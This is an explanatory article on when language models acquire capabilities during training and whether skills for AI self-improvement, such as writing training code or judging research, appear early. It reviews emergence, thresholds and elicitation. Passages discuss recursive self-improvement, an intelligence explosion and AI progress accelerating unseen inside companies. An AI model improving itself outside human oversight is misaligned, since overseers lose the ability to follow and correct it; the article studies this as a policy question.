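# Which Capabilities Language Models Acquire First, and Whether Skills for Self-Improvement Are Among Them

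## Two ways of training an AI system, and the question of what each learns first

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. It gains its abilities through training, a long process in which another program adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its output improves by some measure. Some abilities appear early in training and others late, and researchers can find the order by testing copies of the model saved along the way.

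A few of the abilities are useful in AI research itself. AI researchers write code, run experiments, check their own work and choose what to study next, and a system that learned to do these things could help build its own successors. We can ask whether such skills come early or late in language models, and also in an older family of AI systems that learn quite differently, by trial and error without any human text.

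### How developers train a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program looks up the token that did come next and shifts the weights slightly, so that the model would have given that token a higher probability. For a text of n tokens, the program tries to lower the quantity

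L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)],

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. Nobody specifies which skills the model should learn. But a model that has picked up something about programming will predict the next line of a program better than one that has not, and the same goes for arithmetic or French grammar, so a single simple objective can produce a great many skills.

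The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pretrained the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. Some of this text was synthetic. The team used its own software to generate about 10 trillion tokens for pretraining, including worked mathematical solutions and reasoning about code. A skill that appears during pretraining may therefore come partly from examples that developers created on purpose.

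Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller and more carefully selected body of data. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, describe it as a bridge to the later stages, aimed at mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens in this stage, including records of AI systems carrying out tasks step by step. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into a usable product. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) instead counts mid-training as the first part of post-training. Whether a skill "was there before post-training" can therefore depend on how a developer labels the stages.

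In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect worked examples of the answers they want, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, much as it earlier learned to predict web pages. For the Laguna models, this training consisted of three passes through roughly 40 billion tokens, most of them about agentic coding, in which a model works on software over many steps.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from its own attempts instead. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a competition problem about counting the pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The model writes out many solutions. A checking program reads each final answer and awards 1 if it is 117 and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the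 weights so that solutions like the successful ones become more likely. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, but with a reward this simple, the model must sometimes find one by chance, or the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

Developers order the later training stages differently. The K2 Team trained its largest model with reinforcement learning first and supervised fine-tuning last. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started with supervised fine-tuning, followed it with preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and ended with reinforcement learning. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and about 47 of those days went to pretraining, mid-training and an extension to longer documents. However, Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning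 from Human Feedback*, describes a rapid rise in the computing that developers use for post-training, especially for reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues later continued their best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days to produce an improved version of their model.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Each stage starts from a checkpoint from the previous stage, and developers save many more in between. Researchers can give the same test to successive checkpoints to see roughly when a skill appeared and in which stage. Few developers publish these intermediate copies, so open projects matter a good deal for studying the order of learning. The K2 Team released 380 of them across six models, and Ettinger and colleagues released all of theirs.

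### How an agent learns from scratch

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, the learner, through interaction with an environment, which is whatever responds to the agent's actions, such as a maze, a board game, or a simulated robot arm. It does not require a language model or any text. At each step, the agent receives some information about the environment and chooses an action. The environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, a rule that usually assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. Learning means changing the policy so that rewards go up.

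Lambert illustrates the loop with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. It observes the temperature and can only turn the heater on or off. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone earn more reward than the opposite choices, so over many rounds of trial and error the learning algorithm makes them more probable, and the thermostat eventually behaves sensibly.

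Most tasks take more than one good move, so the agent tries to maximise its reward over time, which researchers write as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a case with γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 is then worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, which gives the agent a mild reason to hurry. With γ at zero, only the immediate reward would count.

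An agent trained from scratch enters this loop with random weights and no human text or demonstrations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes one such agent, AlphaZero, which was given only the rules of each game. An agent like this learns from the results of its own actions, and it can learn only the skills that its environment lets it practice. If it trains only on chess, it never encounters a computer program, and more chess training will not teach it to write one. This limits what we can conclude from a game-playing agent's inability to code.

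### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The terms used for the thermostat also apply to the late training of a language model. In Clay and colleagues' account, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the environment only adds that token to the text until the checking program delivers its reward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly treats a language model's environment more as the arrangement that supplies feedback than as a place. For some tasks the environment is more like a place, as when the K2 Team's models practised inside sandboxes (sealed-off computer systems), with search engines and with simulated users.

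The loops can look nearly identical, then, and the difference lies in where they start. Lambert's comparison of the two has the standard agent learning its policy from random weights, while the language model's policy comes from pretraining. In the words of Clay and colleagues, reinforcement learning on a language model "does not need to explore from scratch", because it can draw on what the model already knows. Developers often go further and penalise the model for drifting away from that knowledge. In the version that Clay and colleagues give, the algorithm maximises the average of

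r(x, y)/c − D(π ‖ π₀)

over prompts x and the model's answers y. Here r is the reward, π is the current policy and π₀ is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the two have moved apart, and the constant c sets how heavily that distance weighs against the reward. A newly started chess agent has no π₀ worth staying close to.

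Ettinger and colleagues have one set of models that skip supervised fine-tuning but start from the finished base model, which was pretrained on trillions of tokens. They call these models "RL-Zero", a name that can mislead because it suggests learning from nothing. The base model's mid-training data even included instructions and written-out reasoning, which the developers added to prepare the model for later stages. The word "agent" can mislead too, since developers also use it for a language model that works with tools over many steps.

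A comparison between the two ways of training has to classify systems by their starting point. A system that begins from a pretrained model is not an agent trained from scratch, however much reinforcement learning it goes through afterwards. For example, a language model that writes good programs after a round of reinforcement learning may owe that skill to the human-written code in its pretraining data. Counting the skill as one that reinforcement learning teaches first could credit trial and error with knowledge the model already had. It would also put language models on both sides of the comparison, which would then show very little.

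### Why the order matters

The concern behind the question goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

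In Good's argument, the machine is skilled at design because it is skilled at everything. Real systems may not develop that way. A system might become useful for AI research while it is still poor at much else that people do, and it could then speed up AI research before it changed many other fields. If research skills came last, the system would already be general by the time it could improve itself, and people would have had a chance to see its effects in other kinds of work.

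Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) discuss this difference in *When AI Builds AI*, their account of a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They write that AI that can automate AI research might turn out to be narrow or general, and that if it is narrow, there could be a delay between heavy automation inside the companies and large effects outside them. The length of the delay would depend partly on how much data the system needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and on how far other fields rely on slow experiments in which each result shapes the next trial. Governments could use such a delay to prepare, but only if they knew it had begun. They also describe a less comfortable possibility, in which progress accelerates out of sight inside a few companies and outsiders notice little until very capable systems begin to operate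 in the world.

The order also matters for how we judge the weaknesses of current AI. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Toner says that people who point out these weaknesses are often told they will last only until AI can automate AI research and fix itself. This prediction assumes that AI will acquire research skills while it still has the other weaknesses. Toner accepts that the prediction may be right, but she thinks AI may well stay uneven, and she asks for more curiosity about which capabilities come first and how long the gaps between them last.

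Early research skills would not be enough to set off an explosion. Some workshop participants expected progress to remain limited by the parts of research AI cannot do, as in Amdahl's law from computer science. If AI did 60 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only two and a half times as fast. Others thought that the remaining obstacles would fall quickly as progress sped up, or that AI would take over more and more research and still run into diminishing returns. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle this disagreement in advance. Evidence about the order of learning can show which skills are likely to be available early, but how much those skills would speed up research is a separate question.

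The question is whether training on human text gives a system the skills for building better AI sooner than an agent starting from nothing would learn them, and sooner than the system learns most other abilities. "Sooner" might mean with less computing, earlier in a system's own sequence of learning, or before the system is broadly competent, and the answer may differ for each. In late 2026, language models already do much of the coding at leading AI companies, while people still direct and judge the larger research effort. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's model Claude had written or co-written 80 percent of that company's code as of May.

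## What counts as a skill for improving oneself

A model that writes training code for its successor is helping to build better AI. Researchers often also call it self-improvement when a model rereads its own answer and fixes a mistake, though it is less clear that this should count. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that common terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward" and "self-evolve" are used for work that differs widely in ambition. Self-improvement skills may appear very early if fixing a mistake counts, but they may not have appeared yet if only directing a research programme does.

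AI companies also have practical reasons to care about self-improvement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm, lists AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity.

### Three tests

A self-improvement skill is a learned ability that a system can use to make itself or its successors more capable. An ability must pass three tests to count:

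- The system learned the ability, and nobody programmed it in.
- The system can apply the ability to itself or to its successors.
- Using the ability makes one of them more capable, in a way that outlasts the current task or carries over to other tasks.

The requirement of learning is there because a program can get better without having any skill at improvement. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used the results of its games to play better, but the skill at improvement was Samuel's. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, point out that the program's learning algorithm stayed fixed, and class it as an advanced learning system rather than a self-improving one.

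*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the "self" in self-improvement in a purely structural sense, for a process in which AI helps to produce better AI. An AI can take part in this process without being self-aware or editing its own code. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the process can run through a system of AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers. A model that helps to train its successor therefore counts, even if its own weights never change.

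For lasting gains, Ren and colleagues offer a useful piece of notation. They describe an agent at time t as a pair (θₜ, Σₜ), where θₜ stands for the model's weights and Σₜ for its scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. While it works, the agent also has a temporary state, such as the conversation so far, which the system usually discards when the task ends. A step of self-improvement has the form

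(θₜ, Σₜ) → (θₜ₊₁, Σₜ₊₁),

where the agent's own activity produced the information behind the change. A change to the temporary state alone does not count. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) draws a similar line for robots: an adaptation that disappears at the next reset earns the lowest of four levels, and a gain that survives into later independent attempts earns the next one up.

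The change also has to help. Alessio, in *Can coding agents self-improve?*, asked two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, to build whatever tools would make them more productive. GPT-5 wrote 17, including one for searching code and one for spotting unreliable tests. He then asked both models to move a podcasting program to a new architecture, a job that would have taken him four or five hours. Both nearly managed it on the first try, and both reported that they had used none of the new tools. He had them build better tools and repeat the job, and GPT-5 didn't use those either. The models had used a learned skill to try to improve their own work and gained nothing from it. This was a single task, and Alessio wondered whether it was too easy, so it doesn't prove that such tools are useless. But it means we should measure the gain before we credit a model with improving itself.

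None of the tests requires a system to get better at improving itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces that stricter idea, recursive self-improvement, to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who meant improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve as well as its performance on tasks. A model could train on its own best solutions and get better at mathematics without getting better at training models. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can keep producing better agents while its method of improvement stays the same. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) proposes a check for the stricter property. The old and new methods of improvement start from the same system, with the same experience and budget, and the new one must produce the better result across tasks.

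The robot paper also requires that no human edit the system while it improves. This makes sense for judging whether a whole process is autonomous, but it is too strict for judging whether a system has a skill. A model that writes good training code has that skill even if an engineer asked for the code.

### Five kinds of skill, in rising order of reach

The most limited kind is correcting an answer in progress. *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of models that handle images as well as text, calls this self-refinement and distinguishes it from self-improvement. Self-refinement, r₁ = R(r₀, c), uses the context c to turn a response r₀ into a new response r₁. Self-improvement, m₁ = I(m₀, D), trains a model m₀ on data D that it helped to prepare, producing a new model m₁. A correction gives the user a better answer but leaves the model just as likely to make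 the same mistake later. Correction alone therefore fails the test of lasting gain, but it passes if the corrected answers become training data. Even the temporary gain is unreliable, since language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as an error message from a program, as Chen and colleagues report.

A model has a more powerful skill if it can judge its own answers well enough to train on them. Suppose a model answers 40 percent of problems correctly and, when it reviews its answers, accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 36 correct ones and 18 wrong ones, so about 67 percent of the answers it keeps are correct. The rise from 40 to 67 percent is the model's generation-verification gap, and training on the kept answers can build some of that gain into its weights. If the model accepted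 correct and wrong answers at the same rate, the kept answers would still be 40 percent correct. The model may improve even more if an answer key or software tests do the filtering, but then it is not judging its own answers.

Language models can also learn a new task from context. A model that reads a few worked examples of an unfamiliar puzzle may solve the next one without any change to its weights. What it learns helps with every later puzzle in the session, not just a single answer. Whether this counts as self-improvement is debatable. Ren and colleagues call it "short-horizon self-improvement" in their history of the field, but their formal definition excludes it because the system discards the temporary state where the learning took place. Learning from context clearly counts if the system saves what it learned, for instance as notes that the scaffold supplies to later sessions.

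Saving notes is already a small case of a model rewriting its own scaffold. Ren and colleagues divide the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, such as the rules for when to try again. An agent that adds a useful tool, or rewords a standing instruction that kept causing errors, will do better on its next task with the same weights. Ren and colleagues describe such changes as typically faster and easier to undo than changes to the weights, but more dependent on context. They also separate skills that act on the outside task, such as a routine for filling in web forms, from skills that act on the agent's own configuration, such as a routine for writing new routines. *SIA* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly worked on scaffolds with the weights held fixed, or on the weights with the scaffold held fixed.

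Among skills for self-improvement, AI research has the widest effect, because a good result can improve many later systems as well as the one that found it. It has three parts. Engineering covers writing code, setting up computing infrastructure and overseeing training. Running specified experiments means answering a question when someone else has set both the question and the measure of success. Research judgement is the ability to decide which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likens these parts to the stages of a career at the company: new employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced ones receive a goal and find their own approach, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

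*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides AI research and development more finely. Named after the US government's database of occupations, it lists more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Epoch AI split the tasks that call for taste especially finely, because people disagree about how soon AI could do them. Agents' performance also varies within engineering. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models.

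Most benchmarks cover only part of this range. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that they mainly measure software engineering and provide much less evidence on whether AI can come up with research ideas and rank them. A high score is therefore good evidence of engineering skill but weak evidence of research judgement.

### Hard cases

AlphaZero became far better at chess by playing against itself, and the gains lasted. Self-play as a whole still fails the test of learning, because AlphaZero learned chess, while people wrote the loop in which it played games, recorded the results and adjusted its weights. But it did learn to estimate who was winning, and those estimates guided the fixed search that produced its training examples. This learned judgement helps the program improve, so it is a narrow counterpart to a language model's judgement of its own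 answers. It works for only one game at a time, and only in the role the programmers gave it.

In neural architecture search, a program designs neural networks. In one version, a controller learns to propose designs that score well. Its ability is learned and the designs last, but it usually designs networks for other tasks, such as recognising images, rather than successors to itself, so the ability fails the test of aim. It would pass if the controller designed better controllers. A search that follows fixed rules that people wrote fails the test of learning too.

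AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs. Its search procedure is also fixed, as *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes, so that procedure does not count as a learned skill. The models' ability to write code does count as a skill for self-improvement, because they learned it and Chen and colleagues include AlphaEvolve among the systems whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure for developing AI.

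Speeding up training code passes the test of aim even if the model doesn't know that the code has anything to do with its own future. The test depends on what an ability can do, and developers could use this one on the code that trains the next model. Anthropic runs an evaluation of roughly this kind on each new model, which must make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. A large speed-up is evidence of the skill, but it doesn't improve a successor until someone uses the code.

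A model that writes its own practice problems also has a skill for improving itself. Liu and colleagues describe two examples. In Absolute Zero, the model invents reasoning tasks and a program checks them by running code. In R-Zero, training alternates between a Challenger that sets problems and a Solver that attempts them, so that both improve. People wrote the outer loop, as they did for AlphaZero, but the model has learned to do part of a teacher's work, and the improvement is stored in its weights. Chen and colleagues note that this "zero-data" approach starts from a base model, as the RL-Zero models do.

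Finally, ordinary studying passes all three tests. People are not born knowing how to take notes or quiz themselves before an exam. They learn these techniques, apply them to themselves and keep what they gain. This result is fair, because the definition picks out an ordinary ability that many learners have and does not imply runaway growth. A student who learns French this way has improved at French, but she would have to get better at studying to meet Yudkowsky's stricter standard.

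### Whether coding is enough

Many of the cases that pass involve code, which suggests that coding is a self-improvement skill by itself, even if the model can do nothing else that researchers do. AI systems are trained and tested with software, which also prepares their data and makes up their scaffolds. A model that is good at programming can work on this software too, and improving it produces lasting gains in the capability of the resulting systems. *From AGI to ASI* lends this some support, since it defines recursive self-improvement, in its narrowest sense, as AI systems producing better code and designs for the next generation.

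The argument is weakest in the step from better software to more capable systems. A model can write a lot of code that makes no difference to capability. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that a change to one component need not improve a system's general ability to do research. So the argument shows that coding can be a self-improvement skill, but not how much improvement it will bring, which depends on whatever else is in short supply.

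Generating training data may count as a skill for self-improvement. A model can write a program that generates a million practice problems, but it also needs some way to tell good solutions from bad ones, and coding skill helps little if nobody can write a program to check them. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and code, and works less well where they are hard to check.

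Compute, the supply of processing power, may also be a bottleneck. Amdahl's law applies here too. If an experiment takes one day to program and ten days to run, a model that writes the program instantly only shortens the cycle from eleven days to ten. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) predicts that compute will matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per active experimenter at the company reached a record in August 2026 as researchers adopted coding agents, but the company's computing supply had also grown a great deal, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone. Coding can ease this limit somewhat, because faster training code allows more experiments on the same machines. How much it can help is uncertain, because a 52-fold speed-up of code for a small model does not mean that similar savings remain in large training runs that expert engineers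 have already tuned.

The objection about judgement is the most serious. If a model cannot tell which experiments are worth running, faster coding may only produce more unnecessary experiments. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories and found that high-level planning still made up a minimal share.

Anthropic replies that AI research rarely depends on sudden insight and mostly involves scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which models are already good at. It argues that even if Claude never develops good research taste, each researcher can direct far more work than before, and the gains will compound. This is plausible, though Anthropic is describing its own product. Anthropic also concedes much of the objection, because in its scenario coding speeds up AI research only when people supply the judgement.

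## What it means for one capability to come before another

To check whether coding comes before research judgement, we need a rule for when a model has acquired a skill. Researchers usually record the skill's emergence time, which is the first checkpoint at which the model passes a stated score. One skill comes before another if its emergence time is earlier.

Under this rule, the researcher must choose a threshold (the score that counts as having the skill), a clock (the measure of how far training has gone) and a method of elicitation (the prompting, tools or light training used to bring out what the model can do). Any of these choices can change which skill comes first.

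### How a threshold can reverse the order

Suppose that a model takes two tests at four checkpoints and gets these scores, in percent:

| Tokens seen | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 30 | 20 |
| 200 billion | 55 | 38 |
| 400 billion | 75 | 40 |
| 800 billion | 90 | 41 |

With a fixed threshold of 50 percent, A emerges at 200 billion tokens, but B never emerges because the model never scores above 41 percent on it.

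A researcher could instead count a skill as acquired once the model reaches 80 percent of its best score on the task. The best score on A is 90, so the model has to reach 72, which it does at 400 billion tokens. The best score on B is 41, so the model has to reach 32.8, which it does at 200 billion. The model now acquires B first, although none of the scores has changed.

A fixed threshold marks when the model could do a task to a given standard, which is what matters to anyone who wants to use the skill. A relative threshold marks when the model had done most of its learning on the task. In the example, the model stops improving at B early but still gets more than half of the answers wrong, so it would be strange to say it mastered B before A. Relative thresholds also depend on when training ends. If another 800 billion tokens raised the score on B to 80, the threshold would rise to 64,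 and B's emergence time would jump from 200 billion tokens to 1,600 billion. In a study of real models, *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the order of skills was much less consistent across models under relative thresholds than under fixed ones.

A fixed threshold can mean different things on different tests. A score of 50 percent is what guessing would earn on a true-or-false test, but it may be impressive on a test with open answers. The choice of threshold can also affect which capability appears to come first. At a threshold of 35 percent, A and B would tie at 200 billion tokens, and only extra checkpoints between 100 and 200 billion could separate them.

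### What each clock measures

Within a single training run, tokens, computation and elapsed time all increase together, so a skill that comes first by one measure comes first by all three. The choice of measure becomes important when we compare different systems.

The number of tokens seen is the easiest measure of training progress to use, and it works well for tracking one model or comparing models of the same size on the same data. It misleads when the sizes differ, because larger models tend to learn more from each token. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested open models with 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). The larger ones learned to continue a repeated sequence after fewer training steps on average, though the timing varied at random between runs. But each step takes more compute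 in a larger model, so learning a skill in fewer steps need not reduce the total compute.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training requires, measures that cost. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the common formula

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens therefore takes the same compute as one with 6 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, about 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, although their token counts differ by a factor of six. Compute suits questions about cost, and researchers can count it for any kind of training. It is a poorer guide to how much a model has learned. Developers can divide the same compute well or badly between parameters and tokens, and *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that different pretraining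 data can lead to different test results at the same compute.

Comparing models of different sizes shows roughly how large a model must be to have a skill, but not when in training the skill appeared. Size can also be a misleading way to compare finished models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects from history to law. On large groups of these subjects, performance emerged at 280 billion parameters in the Gopher models and at 70 billion in Chinchilla. Both models had used about 5 × 10²³ operations in training, despite the fourfold difference in size.

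Ordering capabilities by calendar date suits governments, which need to know when a skill will be available and how long they have to prepare. Dates are much less informative about learning, because money, data, techniques and commercial priorities all change from year to year. Wei and colleagues' paper gives the example of a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing in 2020, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM did better than guessing in 2022 without the suggested change of architecture, after about 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations. A skill may also arrive early because customers will pay for it. If coding improved quickly after companies invested in it, we could not conclude from the date alone that coding is easy for a language model to learn.

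### Loss as a clock

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, and pretraining loss measures its progress as the average error in those predictions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch with the same data, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and architecture. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters and were tested on 12 sets of English and Chinese questions. When the researchers plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curves, so a small model and a large one with the same loss had about the same skills, even though they had trained on different numbers of tokens to reach it.

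On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two versions of a set of school mathematics problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. When training progress is measured by loss, performance on reading comprehension and common-sense questions therefore improves before performance on exams and mathematics.

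In a much smaller setting, measuring training progress by the number of examples gave a different result from measuring it by loss. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models of several sizes learned to recall and continue sequences. Larger models gained the abilities after fewer training examples, but one of the abilities appeared in all the models at a loss of about 0.065.

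This agreement holds only when the training data stays the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 checkpoints to study what changes the relation between pretraining loss and loss on test questions. Changing the pretraining data shifted the relation substantially, while changing the architecture made little difference, even when the new one was Mamba, a quite different design. So two models with equal loss may have different skills if one was trained mostly on code and the other mostly on novels. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that equal loss means equal capability only for models that share their pretraining data.

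Even on shared data, scores on some tests do not improve predictably as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed earlier results and found that performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39 percent of cases, and that small changes to an experiment could reverse or remove a trend. Loss also cannot be used to compare language models with agents trained from scratch, because those agents do not predict text and so have no pretraining loss.

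### The dispute over sudden emergence

If a score jumps from near zero to near perfect, almost any threshold gives the same emergence time, but if it climbs slowly, the emergence time depends a good deal on the threshold. We can therefore trust an order of emergence more if skills really do appear suddenly.

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples was a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. LaMDA models improved at about 10²³. Each score came from a separate finished model, so the jumps were between models of different sizes, not between checkpoints of one model.

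Wei and colleagues had already considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. On six tasks, small models assigned higher probability to the correct answers as their size increased, while their test scores remained near chance. Wei and colleagues still thought strict scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where an answer has no partly correct steps.

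Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring explained most of it. Suppose an answer has five tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the test accepts only a perfect answer. If the errors are independent, the accuracy is

p × p × p × p × p = p⁵.

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent, while the average number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p), falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The model is improving steadily, but only the second measure shows this. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors in real answers are not independent, so they also tested the idea on real models.

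Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The jumps in accuracy disappeared when they scored each answer by how much of it was wrong. With more questions, even the small models did better than chance, so some of the earlier scores of zero had come from tests too short to register rare successes. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

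The same arithmetic can create a false order between skills. Suppose two tasks are equally hard per token, but one has single-token answers and the other has five-token answers. The model reaches 50 percent accuracy on the short task when p reaches 0.5, and on the long task only when p reaches about 0.87. The long task seems to emerge later only because its answers are longer. Programs are long, and one wrong token can break them, so coding skill may seem to emerge later on an exact test of coding than on a multiple-choice test of knowledge about code.

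Later work found jumps that remain when the scoring changes. Du and colleagues rescored two of their exams by the probability the model gave the correct choice, and improvement still began only below a certain loss. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that otherwise identical runs could split into groups with and without a skill, even under a continuous measure. Baherwani and colleagues traced some sudden gains to a change inside the model. They took attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, from the first checkpoint that solved a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, which would be hard to explain if the scoring rule had caused the jump.

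By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in test scores but not all, and a 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, reaches much the same conclusion. Barez and colleagues add that such a jump may follow a gradual change inside the model. In some small networks trained on arithmetic, a general method forms slowly while the network still relies on memorised answers, and test scores rise sharply only when the general method takes over. It remains unclear which jumps in test scores reflect sudden internal changes.

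*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before calling a skill emergent, including using a continuous score, reporting easy and hard questions separately, and trying different prompts. The same checks are useful for claims about the order in which capabilities appear. If coding comes before planning under only one scoring rule, that order reflects the rule more than the model.

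### How elicitation changes the date

A model may have most of what it needs for a task and still fail the test because it can't follow the format or the prompt is unhelpful. In the example above, suppose a few worked examples in the prompt raised every score on task B by 15 points and left scores on task A unchanged. B would then score 53 at 200 billion tokens and tie with A under the fixed threshold.

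In Wei and colleagues' survey, GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10²³ training operations to add and subtract numbers of four or five digits when researchers prompted it with examples. Fine-tuning LaMDA models to write out their working began to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1/3,000 as many. The comparison is rough, because the models were different, the fine-tuning taught a method, and beginning to help is a weaker standard than doing well. But it suggests that when a skill appears can depend more on how researchers elicit it than on pretraining.

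Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured the effect systematically. They took checkpoints of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested each one on MMLU and school mathematics, first with examples in the prompt and then after fine-tuning on the task. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher loss, which means at an earlier and weaker checkpoint. More fine-tuning data moved the starting point earlier still. They described the scores with the equation

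score = a × max(E − L, 0) + b,

where L is the model's pretraining loss and b is its score before the skill emerges. The score stays at b until the loss falls below E, and then rises at a rate set by a. Snell and colleagues estimated how E changes with the amount of fine-tuning data, and extended that trend back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This let them predict when later models would begin to succeed from prompting alone. In some cases the prediction worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute as any they had used to make it.

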